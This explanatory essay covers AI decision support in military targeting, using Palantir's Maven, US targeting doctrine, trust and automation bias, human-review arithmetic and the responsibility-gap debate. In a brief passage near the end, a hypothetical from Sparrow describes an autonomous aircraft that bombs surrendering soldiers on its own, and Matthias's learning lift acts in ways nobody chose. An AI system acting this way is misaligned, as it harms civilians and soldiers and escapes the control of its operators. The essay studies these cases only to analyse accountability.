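# Human-machine teams in military decision support: trust, interdependence and accountability

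## How military decision support works

A military decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses data and offers assessments, targets or plans to a person who decides. Commanders have long used such aids, from weather models to calculations of how much damage a bomb will do. Older systems mostly follow rules that a programmer wrote, so the same input always gives the same output. Newer ones use machine learning. For example, a program may label an object as a missile because it resembles the objects that people labelled as missiles in its training data. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns, in observations published with its *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, that users find it harder to see and test the assumptions behind the newer systems' output.

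In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) sort decision support tasks into three groups: awareness (where are the enemy's forces?), planning and execution (which weapon for which target?) and prediction (will this plan work?). They are most sceptical of prediction, unless it rests on well-understood physics, such as predicting where a ballistic missile will land.

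The running example here is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 effort to have computers search drone footage that nobody had time to watch. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Every US combatant command used Maven by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). A Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. NATO bought its own version in six months, according to Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*.

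### One target, from database entry to damage report

The US joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), divides targeting into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of which weapons would work, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment. The phases overlap and repeat. A companion rulebook, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), contains an example target file for an invented communications relay centre in "Country X". The centre is one of six such nodes in the country's air defences, and it also carries civilian communications.

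Before anyone looks at the relay centre, a commander sets objectives, priorities and limits, including a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools. Staff called targeteers then search databases for sites relevant to the objectives. Computers have helped with these searches for years.

Maven adds most at the next step, finding things. CSIS reports that in 2024 the installation at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Maven puts data such as drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around a possible target, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Those figures sound like a rough estimate,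 but they explain the appeal of a system that gathers the data.

Once an analyst proposes the relay centre as a target, staff open an electronic folder for it. The sample folder describes what the site does and estimates that the enemy would lose 15 percent of its early-warning capability for three to six weeks if the site were lost. It also lists a mosque 432 feet to the north-west and another 600 feet to the south-east. Presumably by accident, it gives two conflicting locations for the site, 37 kilometres west-northwest of "Main City" and 32.7 kilometres north-northeast of it. The site is invented, but a real folder could contain the same mistake.

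Target vetting exists to catch such mistakes. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes it as using the national intelligence agencies to verify the intelligence behind a target. In the sample, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency concur and the National Security Agency abstains. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency concurs but comments that an "unidentified area" on the image should be labeled "recreation area" and listed in the file as a collateral damage concern. This correction is an ordinary example of a person contesting an output, and it could save lives. Yet vetting is optional under *JP 3-60*. The commander requests it for targets that carry a high risk of misidentification or that civilians may also use, because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. The commander does not have to follow the agencies' answers.

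In a separate validation step, a board advised by a military lawyer confirms that the target still serves the commander's objectives and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. In the sample, Rear Admiral Smith validates the relay centre and places it on a restricted list, so that nobody may attack it with lethal force before consulting the CIA.

Public descriptions of Maven cover finding and striking targets in much more detail than checking them. Palantir's documentation, as CSIS summarises it, lists six baseline capabilities, none of which is called vetting or legal review. One of the six, "target management", may well include tools that help with both, and the list is not exhaustive.

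Next, staff match weapons to the target and estimate the harm to civilians. The sample gives a casualty estimate of 13 by day and 20 by night. An algorithm in Maven proposes and ranks the aircraft or units that could carry out the strike, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven also generates courses of action, which are plans that specify which forces do what, when, by what route and with which munitions. Under *JP 3-60*, no one may decide on a strike that endangers civilians "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process", and cases above a set threshold go to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

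The commander then approves, rejects or amends a prioritised list of targets, and orders go out. The unit that flies the mission must also check what it receives. Air Force doctrine calls on mission planners to verify coordinates, elevations, fuse settings and collateral damage considerations, but it ties this detailed check to cases where direct electronic transfer "is not possible or fails". So a working data link removes one point at which a person would have reread the numbers.

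After the strike, sensors feed pictures back into Maven and people judge the damage. According to Klare, the system can also review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. An error that no one catches in the first round can therefore be used as data in the second.

In 2018 no single tool automated this whole process. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reported that, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems by 2026. Maven also makes the work much faster. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the output of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement. Its figures do not support the claim about rigour and judgement, because they cover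 the number of targets and staff but not how often the targets were wrong.

### Planned targets and targets that appear

The relay centre is a planned target. It does not move, and staff can work on its folder for weeks. Other targets, such as a missile launcher that leaves its shelter, appear during an operation, and planning staff may never have seen them before. In doctrine, handling the first kind of target is deliberate targeting and handling the second is dynamic targeting. US forces use a shorter sequence for dynamic targeting: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. "Fix" means to confirm the object's identity and exact position, and the "target" step combines validation, the legal check, the choice of weapon and the decision.

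Under *JP 3-60*, the same general standards of diligence apply to planned and fleeting targets, but staff may know a fleeting target in less detail when they attack it. A single aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete the whole targeting sequence with much less coordination. The time available for approval depends heavily on the kind of target, which matters for any claim about human review. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel and many targets may have had finished folders, so this average is not the time any one officer had to review a target.

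### Where a language model comes in

Computer vision labels objects. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, lets analysts query the data in ordinary English. It can also look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft courses of action. Maven's users reach the model through a Palantir layer that includes tools for analysing documents and building assistants. An unnamed official credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. Klare describes commanders using the two together to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance.

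Probasco and colleagues see a particular risk in conversational assistants. Users can ask them anything, including many questions that nobody tested them on, and the fluent replies encourage users to treat the assistant as a companion. By contrast, a tool that only works out what a sniper could see from a given rooftop has a clear scope, and engineers can test it.

The model can also change. Maven used Anthropic's Claude until 2026. The Pentagon dropped Claude after Anthropic refused to lift its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that Maven had moved to other models by September 2026. He said users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better and found Grok much faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's technology chief said the switch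 had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). User preference and speed are poor guides to accuracy, and users who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong now have to learn the same about its successors.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision, whereas with decision support a person makes that decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover decision-support systems. They think these systems were left out because of a mistaken belief that they leave human judgement intact.

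The engineering difference between decision support and an autonomous weapon can be very small. Rozouvan (2026), in *Special Report*, recounts conversations with Palantir representatives about automated strikes. In one example, the platform sends a target straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot need only confirm by releasing the missile. Without that confirmation, much the same software would be running an autonomous weapon. Palantir's UK defence lead said that a human remains in the loop and that the customer decides how far to automate, within the law.

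The software also affects the decision well before anyone confirms it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine an analyst who receives a ranked list of targets with confidence levels and damage estimates, picks one, and asks for strike options. The analyst makes each choice, but only from what the program shows, and so never considers a target or a doubt that it left out. The ICRC describes a related problem it calls the "rubber stamp" trap. When one system merges steps that separate people used to perform, the only judgement left to the last person is whether to rely on the system.

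### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust here means a person's confidence that the machine's outputs are reliable and that it can do its task. Reliance means acting on the output, whatever the person's stated trust. The two often go together, but an officer may doubt a recommendation and approve it anyway because the aircraft is short of fuel, or praise the system in a survey and then recheck every coordinate. Questionnaires measure trust, while records of decisions measure reliance, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

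Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Suppose a program labels vehicles correctly 95 times in 100 over desert and 60 times in 100 over snow (the figures are invented). An analyst who trusts it equally in both places is badly calibrated in at least one. Probasco and colleagues give a real example, a model that learned to spot flooded buildings in Houston and may do poorly on images of Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. A question about whether someone trusts a system therefore needs to specify the task and the setting.

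Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. A tired or hurried person can skip the check without holding any particular belief about the machine, so the ICRC is too narrow in equating automation bias with over-trust.

### Accountability and its neighbours

Suppose a strike on the relay centre kills worshippers in the nearby mosque because someone entered a wrong coordinate years ago and nobody noticed. This raises four questions that people often confuse with one another.

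The person who typed the coordinate, the ranking algorithm, Rear Admiral Smith and the pilot all helped cause the outcome. Moral responsibility is narrower than causation. It concerns who deserves blame, which depends on what each person knew, could have found out and was free to do. Criminal liability is usually narrower still. A court must find that a person committed an offence defined in law, generally with some guilty state of mind, and an honest mistake often does not meet that standard.

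Accountability is the duty of a person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. It comes with the role, so an admiral may owe an explanation, and perhaps lose his post, even if he did nothing blameworthy and broke no law. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that people cannot transfer this duty to a machine or computer program, though it concedes that decision-support systems may make individual criminal responsibility harder to enforce.

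The traditional target folder serves accountability fairly well because it names the sergeant who handled the collateral damage estimate and the admiral who validated the target, and records how each agency voted. A machine-generated ranking has no such record unless its designers build one. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to designate one accountable individual for each engagement that involves such a system, and to keep readable records of the model's reasoning. Designating someone establishes who is accountable but does not ensure that this person can explain the decision.

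Accountability requires the person approving a strike to be willing and able to question, check or reject the machine's output before acting on it. An officer who never does so can explain a bad strike only by saying that the target was on the list. Officers also need feedback to judge how far to trust the machine. If nobody compares its labels with another source, its errors stay hidden and confidence in it stops reflecting its performance. But an officer who challenges everything will lose fleeting targets and may put friendly troops at risk, so officers need to be able to challenge the outputs most likely to be wrong. This takes more than willingness. The ICRC asks for time to deliberate and a second source to check against. Without either, an officer who doubts an output can do little except approve the strike or delay it.

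## What it means to treat human and machine as one unit

Whether an officer can contest an output depends partly on the software, for instance on whether the screen shows how old the data is. Researchers on human-machine teams therefore study the person, the software and their interaction together. Margarita Konaev and Husanjot Chahal, writing in 2021 for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describe human-machine teaming as a relationship with three equally important elements: the person, the machine, and how they interact and depend on each other.

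Konaev and Chahal criticised the way the Pentagon studied trust. The word appeared in 18 of 789 research components on autonomy and 11 of 287 on AI. Engineers had mostly tried to build trust into the machine by making it more transparent, explainable and reliable. Konaev and Chahal consider that work necessary, but they see no guarantee that trust built for one crew will carry over to new members or a different mission. Counting a word is a crude test, since a project on explainable software may study trust under another name. They also do not show that the three elements matter equally, and a single element may explain nearly all of a given failure.

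In a 2022 report, a committee of the US National Academies similarly defined a human-AI team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task (in the chapter *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*). Together, these definitions describe a human-machine team as one unit that does a task and consists of one or more people, one or more machines, and the dependencies between them. The committee adds that a team's performance is "not decomposable to, or an aggregation of, individual performances".

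How well a human and a machine perform together depends partly on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose a program and an officer, each working alone, give the right location for 90 targets in 100. If they make the same ten mistakes, they never disagree, and the pair gets 90 right. If their mistakes are all on different targets, they disagree on 20, and staff who settle each disagreement with a new photograph can get all 100 right.

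The committee does not count a gun, a helmet or a map as a team member because, although each improves a soldier's performance, none has an interdependent role. People who report to a superior and receive orders separately are not a team either. By that standard, even with good software, 20 analysts who each confirm yellow boxes on a screen and never coordinate with one another are not a team.

Researchers can study a person and a machine as one unit without believing that the machine is a teammate. In *Trusted Partners* (2021), the longer report behind the CSET essay, Konaev, Huang and Chahal explicitly apply their account of trust to decision-support software, yet they call the intelligent systems of the time "still largely tools and not true teammates". The National Academies committee likewise found that AI fell well short of what an effective teammate needs. Both judgements predate today's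 language models, but the case for studying the pair together holds regardless of how capable the machine is, because an officer's decision can depend on what even a very simple program shows.

### What each party needs from the other

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) defines interdependence more exactly, as the set of complementary relationships that parties use to manage their dependencies in a joint activity. A party is dependent when it lacks some of the capacity (knowledge, skills, abilities and resources) that it needs to do a job competently on its own.

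Some dependencies are required, or "hard", meaning the job cannot go ahead without them. Others are optional, or "soft", meaning each party could manage alone, but help makes the work faster or more reliable. A colleague who mentions that it has started to rain is offering this optional kind of help. Johnson and colleagues observe that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle optional dependencies.

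Meeting one dependency can create another. A blind person needs a guide dog to navigate, and then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Likewise, in target development, no analyst can watch all 179 data sources that fed Maven at US Central Command, so analysts need software to search them. They then need to know which image each label came from and when a sensor took it. An analyst who found the image by hand would probably have seen the date already.

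Johnson and colleagues derive three requirements from this. Observability means that the human and the machine each show the other the relevant parts of their status and knowledge, and can read the other's signals. Predictability means that each acts consistently enough for the other to plan around it. Directability means that each can influence what the other does, by an order, a suggestion or a warning. Increasing them does not always help, since an analyst with 40 warnings on the screen may read none of them.

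They also propose a table for working out who could help whom with each part of a job. Here is a simplified version for the nomination of the relay centre in "Country X", the invented target from the US rulebook:

| Step | Who can do it | What the other party can add | What the reviewer needs to see or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the sensor data for relay equipment | Software, because the volume is too great for people (required) | An analyst corrects wrong labels (optional) | The image behind each label, and its date |
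| Fix the location | Analyst or software, from the database | Either can compare the entry with a recent image (optional) | The source and age of each coordinate |
| Notice the mosques and the recreation area | Analyst, helped by local knowledge | Software searches the no-strike list and measures distances (optional) | When someone last updated the list |
| Decide whether to nominate | Officer | Software sets out the alternatives (optional) | The sites it ranked lower or left out, and a way to rank them again |

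Most of the entries are optional, so they are easy to neglect. The sample file gives two conflicting locations for the relay centre. A program could easily compare them and warn the analyst, but the file can go forward without that warning.

Directability gets less attention than transparency. *Trusting AI Teammates* (National Academies, 2022), another chapter of the committee's report, recommends studying the two together. An officer may see exactly why a program ranked the relay centre first but have no way to make it drop an outdated source and rank the sites again, so the officer can only accept or reject the list.

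Treating human and machine as one unit differs from the common formula that the machine finds and the human decides. Johnson and colleagues object that dividing tasks this way leaves out the coordination between them. How well the officer decides depends on what the machine passes on. Their demonstration, however, came from the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest in which 26 teams worked on robots for disaster relief. No enemy was trying to deceive the robots, and an operator learns that a robot has fallen over sooner than an analyst learns that a coordinate is wrong. Their method is good for finding missing links in a design, but it does not predict how many errors a team will catch.

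### When review beats the machine alone

The National Academies committee knew of no model that put numbers on the relative importance of a team's characteristics. Simple arithmetic can still show when a human check helps. Let p be the probability that the machine's output is right. Let d be the probability that the reviewer catches a wrong output, and f the probability that the reviewer wrongly rejects a right one. Assume that staff correct every error the reviewer catches, and that a wrongly rejected output counts as an error. Then:

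team accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d

The first term covers right outputs that survive review, and the second covers wrong outputs that the reviewer catches. The machine alone has accuracy p, so review improves on it only when

(1 − p)d > pf

Of 1,000 nominations from a machine that is right 90 percent of the time (p = 0.9), 900 are right and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who catches half the errors (d = 0.5) and rejects 5 percent of the right nominations (f = 0.05) corrects 50 and spoils 45, so accuracy rises to 0.905. If the reviewer catches only a tenth of the errors (d = 0.1), they correct 10 and still spoil 45, so accuracy falls to 0.865, which is worse than the machine alone.

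The same person can be either reviewer, depending on the sources they check. Suppose 80 of the 100 errors come from outdated database entries and 20 from mislabelled images. An officer with a recent photograph spots half of each kind, or 50. With the same skill and care, but checking against the same outdated database, that officer finds none of the 80 and half of the 20, or 10. The figure d therefore describes the reviewer, the machine and their sources together, and testing the officer alone would not reveal it.

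Good calibration does not solve this problem, because an officer may know that the machine is right nine times in ten without knowing which tenth to reject. In its chapter on trust, the National Academies committee cites mixed results on whether calibrated trust improves performance. It also cites an analysis concluding that calibration makes no difference when the person and the machine perform well and badly on the same cases. If both would be wrong about the same relay centre, for example, the officer will be wrong whether or not they rely on the machine.

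The condition can also be written as d/f > p/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one. With p = 0.99, the ratio must exceed 99. As machines improve, a reviewer must get better at telling wrong outputs from right ones to avoid doing harm.

The vehicle-labelling program described earlier is right 95 times in 100 over desert and 60 times in 100 over snow. If reviewers in both places correct half of its errors (d = 0.5) and wrongly change 5% of its correct labels (f = 0.05), review lowers accuracy over desert from 0.95 to about 0.93 but raises it over snow from 0.60 to 0.77. Commanders with few reviewers would therefore do best to have them check the labels made over snow.

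All these figures are invented. Real values of d and f vary with fatigue, time pressure and the case, so experimenters try to measure them. An armed force could estimate its own values by planting known errors in exercises and counting catches and false alarms. After a bad strike, an investigator who treats human and machine as one unit would want those counts. The investigator would also ask what the screen showed, whether the officer could see how old the data was, and whether a second source was available.

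### When one kind of error is worse

The calculation so far treats a strike on the wrong building and a missed relay centre as equally bad. Few people would. Let W be the cost of acting on a wrong output and R the cost of rejecting a right one. Review now reduces the expected cost when

(1 − p)dW > pfR

The reviewer with the outdated database, who made accuracy worse, is worth having if W is more than 4.5 times R, compared with 0.9 times R for the reviewer with a recent photograph.

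Suppose that hitting the wrong site is ten times as bad as losing a real target. If no one reviews 1,000 nominations, 100 of which are wrong, the harm is equivalent to losing 1,000 real targets. The weak reviewer reduces that to 945, and the reviewer with a recent photograph reduces it to 545, a reduction about eight times as large.

With other weights, review can increase the total harm. If the target is a missile launcher about to fire on friendly troops, failing to strike it might be twice as bad as a wrong strike. If a wrong strike counts as one unit of harm, 1,000 unreviewed nominations then cause 100 units, and the better-equipped reviewer raises the total to 140. If failing to strike the launcher were three times as bad, review would raise the total to 185.

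Review also takes time, which delays both right and wrong outputs. In the ten-to-one case, the weak reviewer saves 55 units over 1,000 nominations. That saving disappears if the average delay does more harm than about a twentieth of a lost target. Commanders have to choose W and R, since they can't be calculated. The harm falls on worshippers in the mosque in one case and on troops within range of the launcher in the other.

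### The case for calling the machine a tool

In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his 2021 book, the computer scientist Shneiderman argues that "teammate" is the wrong word for a computer, partly because he thinks it blurs responsibility. He notes that the US Air Force switched from calling its drones "unmanned" to "remotely piloted" to make clear that someone is flying them.

Shneiderman also thinks the word leads to bad design. One team built a rescue robot that sent its operators text messages describing what it "saw", when a photograph would have shown them more, and faster. Similarly, a chat assistant that summarises an image of the relay centre in a fluent paragraph may leave out the playground that an analyst would have noticed in the picture. Shneiderman prefers what he calls supertools, such as the Bloomberg Terminal, which shows financial traders a great deal of data at once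 and leaves the decision to them.

Shneiderman also quotes Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who concluded that "robots fail as teammates". They argued that calling a robot a teammate encourages people to treat it as they would a human colleague, which leads to disappointment. Nass's opinion carries some weight because his earlier experiments had shown how readily people respond socially to computers.

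There is some evidence that people behave differently when a partner is described as a teammate rather than a tool. Greenberg and Marble (2023), in *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming*, describe an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which participants worked with either a person or an autonomous system. The experimenters told some participants to collaborate with a teammate and others to direct a tool. Those told they had a teammate sent significantly more messages about the task, whether their partner was a person or a machine. But participants sent acknowledgements and messages about performance only to people. More messages may help a team coordinate, but the experiment does not show that anyone caught more errors.

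Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024), in *What, Why and When?*, a study for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, accept that a machine could one day be a teammate, but think armed forces use the word for almost anything. The British defence ministry describes human-machine teaming as the effective integration of humans, AI and robotics into warfighting systems. By that description, a drone operator and software that recognises a target and passes it to the artillery would count as a team. Rickli and colleagues say a real team needs shared mental models, shared awareness of the situation, two-way communication, real autonomy and tasks that move between members as needed. They place relationships on a scale from tool through collaboration to team, and put Project Maven between tool and collaboration.

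That placement relies on a 2017 description of Maven as software that flagged objects in video. Users can now question Maven in ordinary English, which moves it some way along the scale, though answering questions is still far from sharing an understanding of the operation. The complaint about loose language is better supported. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a 2025 survey by Chen, Yoon and colleagues, distinguishes "collaboration" from "teaming" largely by rating the level of collaboration medium in the first and high in the second.

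The National Academies committee replied directly to Shneiderman. It pointed out that armed forces have long worked with dogs and birds, so members of a military team need not all be human. It added that calling a machine a teammate does not make it equal to a person in authority or responsibility. It also argued that the need for coordination grows as machines become more capable.

Shneiderman is more persuasive about the word "teammate" than about whether to study human and machine as one unit. His favourite examples, such as surgical robots and cameras, let users see what they are controlling, whereas a ranked list of targets does not show what the program left out. His own method, watching people use software in their work, already treats user and tool together, and he could accept all of the arithmetic above. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, find the whole tool-or-teammate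 debate "quite sterile" and suggest "sidekick" instead.

The tool view gives an investigator a clear place to start. In *Human-Centered AI*, a 2021 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman calls for audit trails and the equivalent of a flight data recorder in every robot. After a strike on the mosque, the investigator would recover the log, reconstruct the display, and find out who had tested the software and whether users had reported near misses. The log may show that the officer approved the target in four seconds, but it will not show whether the officer had doubts and saw no way to act on them.

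### Handlers and working animals

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, offers the military working dog as a better model. A combat assault dog is highly trained and usually reliable, but its handler cannot see its reasons and it may act against orders. Wood thinks people should treat opaque AI systems as they would treat such a dog. He considers it risky, if not negligent, to use them like a hammer. He argues that handlers should regard the system as a collaborator, whether or not it is really an agent.

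Wood's main claim is that trust depends more on familiarity than on transparency. A tank commander may sense that something is wrong with the vehicle without being able to explain why. Wood therefore wants handlers involved while engineers are still training the system. The handlers should learn what data went into it, watch it make mistakes and try to trick it. In the field they should be able to halt a strike, and afterwards they should help troubleshoot the system and have a say in retraining it.

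If this works, it raises d without raising f. An analyst who has watched a program confuse water towers with antennas knows which labels to recheck and can leave the rest alone. Wood concedes that familiarity does not automatically let people predict what a system will do, and that handlers also need some technical knowledge.

He also warns against treating trust as a single quantity. A system may detect enemy vehicles reliably but take no account of the civilians beside them. The same warning applies to p, because a program that gives the relay centre's location correctly 99 times in 100 may still be poor at detecting mosques.

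Wood acknowledges that the comparison between dogs and machines does not always hold. A fault in networked software can spread across many platforms, whereas one dog's mistake does not spread to other dogs. People can also become too attached to machines. He cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot, even though such robots are used to keep soldiers out of danger.

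Decision-support software and its users are harder to treat as one unit than a dog and its handler. A handler works with one dog for years, but Maven has more than 100,000 users, most of whom cannot help to train it. When the Pentagon replaced Maven's language model in 2026, those users in effect had to get to know a new system. A handler also sees at once when a dog bites the wrong person, whereas an analyst may never learn that a label was wrong. Without that feedback, long experience can make people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

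On this view, the investigator would start by asking how long the reviewing officer had worked with this version of the software, whether the officer had ever seen it fail, whether anyone had passed on the faults that other units had found, and whether the officer could have stopped the strike. These questions would reveal problems that the log does not record, such as an officer having used the system for a year without ever seeing it make a mistake.

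### The organisation as the unit

The fault in a decision may lie in a database that neither the officer nor the software maintains, so examining only those two could miss it. Two research traditions start from this point. Edwin Hutchins studied navigation teams on US Navy ships and described their work as distributed cognition. Some sailors take bearings, others pass them on and record them, and someone plots them on a chart, so no single sailor works out the ship's position alone. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods used the term "joint cognitive system" for people and machines that together keep a process under control. They judged such a system by how well it did that, and drew its boundary to suit the question being studied.

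The National Academies committee gives a modern example, the response to the 2021 apartment building collapse in Surfside, Florida. Soldiers, police, search dogs and drones took part, and people had to process the drones' data by hand after each flight. A study of one pilot and one drone would have left out the people who processed the data. Writing about military robots in *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) call the command and control system "the connective tissue" between people and machines.

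Organisations also shape trust. Konaev and Chahal point out in their CSET essay that military units have their own cultures, which affect whether people accept an algorithm's conclusion, follow their own intuition or ask someone more senior. The National Academies committee adds that reputation and gossip matter, and that researchers have neglected such influences. For example, an officer may trust a program on the first day because their colleagues do.

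Adding a second reviewer also changes the arithmetic. Suppose either of two reviewers can reject a nomination, each with d = 0.5 and f = 0.05, and their judgements are independent. Together they catch 75 percent of the errors but wrongly reject almost 10 percent of the right outputs. With p = 0.9, accuracy falls from 0.905 with one reviewer to 0.887 with two. But if a wrong strike is ten times as bad as a lost target, the second reviewer cuts the harm per 1,000 nominations from 545 units to about 338, where one unit is the harm of one lost target.

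That benefit depends on the second reviewer seeing something the first did not. If both use the same sources and catch exactly the same errors, but raise false alarms independently, the cost rises to about 588. Requiring a second sign-off can therefore make an organisation's decisions worse, and neither reviewer could discover this by looking only at their own work.

An investigator who treated the organisation as the unit would ask who was responsible for updating the relay centre's entry and why nobody had done so. The investigator would also ask how many nominations there were per shift, whether the commander had requested target vetting, and whether the agencies had enough people to do it. The answers might explain why an able officer with working software still approved the wrong target.

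The drawback of treating a whole organisation as the unit is that it has no obvious boundary. An inquiry into an accident could extend to the contractor, the training budget and the legislators who approved it, and almost any accident can look inevitable in hindsight once enough causes are considered. A wide unit is also hard to test, because rerunning a headquarters with one procedure changed is harder than rerunning a task with one officer and one screen. It also becomes harder to decide who should answer for the result as more people are included.

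A sensible inquiry would begin with the officer and the software and widen only when the evidence requires it. If the officer could have opened a recent photograph of the site with one click but did not, the investigator should study the officer, the screen and the time available. The investigator should also talk to the people who decide what the satellites photograph if nobody had photographed the site for years.

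## Arguments about who answers for a joint decision

An inquiry can establish why a strike went wrong without settling who should answer for it. Suppose the software in "Country X" nominates a seventh relay centre with a displayed confidence of 94 percent, but the building is really a bakery with an old antenna on its roof. An analyst approves the nomination in eight seconds, and a colonel signs it that evening along with 39 others. The strike kills eleven people. Nicholas Carroll described a similar case in 2026 in The Forge, an Australian defence department publication. He considered whether the blame lay with the operator who trusted the system under time pressure, the developers who trained it on flawed data, the commander who approved its use, or nobody.

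Philosophers worry most about the last answer, which they call a responsibility gap or an accountability gap. The terms cover harms for which it would be unfair to make any person or body answer, and harms for which nobody answers in practice. The rules may need to change in the first case, but if blame would be fair and nobody assigns it, someone needs to apply the existing rules.

### The argument for a gap

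*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) started the debate with mostly civilian examples, including a Mars rover, a robot dog and the lifts in an office tower. With an ordinary machine, the manual describes what the machine will do, and the operator accepts responsibility by using it as described. The person who lights a candle answers for the fire if it burns a house down, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A machine that keeps learning while it works upsets this arrangement, because no manual can list everything it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that has adapted to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the company. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building chose it.

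Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers may have warned the buyer about the system's limits, and they could not control what it learned later. The commander sent the aircraft out but did not pick the target. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to really control them but are too young to bear the blame.

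Put together, the argument has seven steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over it.
2. The people who build a learning machine cannot predict or control everything it does.
3. The people who operate it cannot do so either.
4. The machine cannot bear responsibility.
5. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm it does.
6. A just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it.
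7. So armed forces should not use such machines.

The last two steps are Sparrow's. He thinks we owe it to enemies and their grieving relatives to ensure that someone can say who decided on a death and why. Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines and wanted morality and law to adapt.

### What changes when a person approves each strike

Sparrow accepts that human approval avoids his dilemma in the short to medium term. It does so by changing step 3. The analyst cannot control how the software ranks the bakery, but he controls the strike because he can refuse to approve it.

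In Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* (2024), Arthur Holland Michel argues that AI systems do not fail, barring hacking or a technical malfunction. If a program labels a child with a stick as an adult with a gun, it has run as its designers built it, and the people who act on the label are at fault. It is odd to say that such a program has not failed, but the argument is right about the law, which places obligations on people.

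Step 1 requires both knowledge and control, but a veto provides only control. Sparrow raises the same problem with the example of a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marking friend and foe. He asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if an icon is wrong. Matthias says that supervision fails when the machine has information the operator lacks or works too fast to follow. An analyst with eight seconds and a confidence score may face both problems.

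Matthias gives up on checking too soon. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. He says nobody would need the program if an expert could verify every diagnosis. That would follow only if checking an answer took as much work as finding it. An analyst can't search as much data as the software, but with a recent photograph and two minutes he might well notice a queue outside a bakery. The armed force he works for decides whether he gets the photograph and the time.

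Step 2 also matters less than it seems, because people can be responsible for a risk without foreseeing the particular accident. An artillery officer answers for shells that land off target, as Sparrow acknowledges. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that a properly trained commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system can be culpable for the civilians it kills.

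Matthias argues that error statistics do not help assign responsibility, because a good average does not rule out an error in a given instance. In the colonel's case, they would help a great deal. If the software is right nine times in ten and its errors are independent, the chance that all 40 nominations are right is about 1.5 percent. She can therefore know that the list almost certainly contains a mistake, even though she does not know which building is the bakery.

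On step 6, Sparrow accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents. He objects to a means of war only if it typically makes it impossible to hold someone responsible. His objection would therefore apply to a system with human approval only if the system made this impossible routinely, rather than in a few hard cases.

Simpson argues in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* that a commander who follows the guidance of the people who approved a decision-support system escapes blame for a bad result and loses credit for a good one. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that baffled expert commentators at the time. Simpson expects military software to recommend courses of action that look just as strange, such as sending a tank where any officer would send infantry. The commander cannot judge such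 a plan by the usual principles, because it breaks them. She has only the system's general reliability to go on, and that is the concern of the people who approved it for use.

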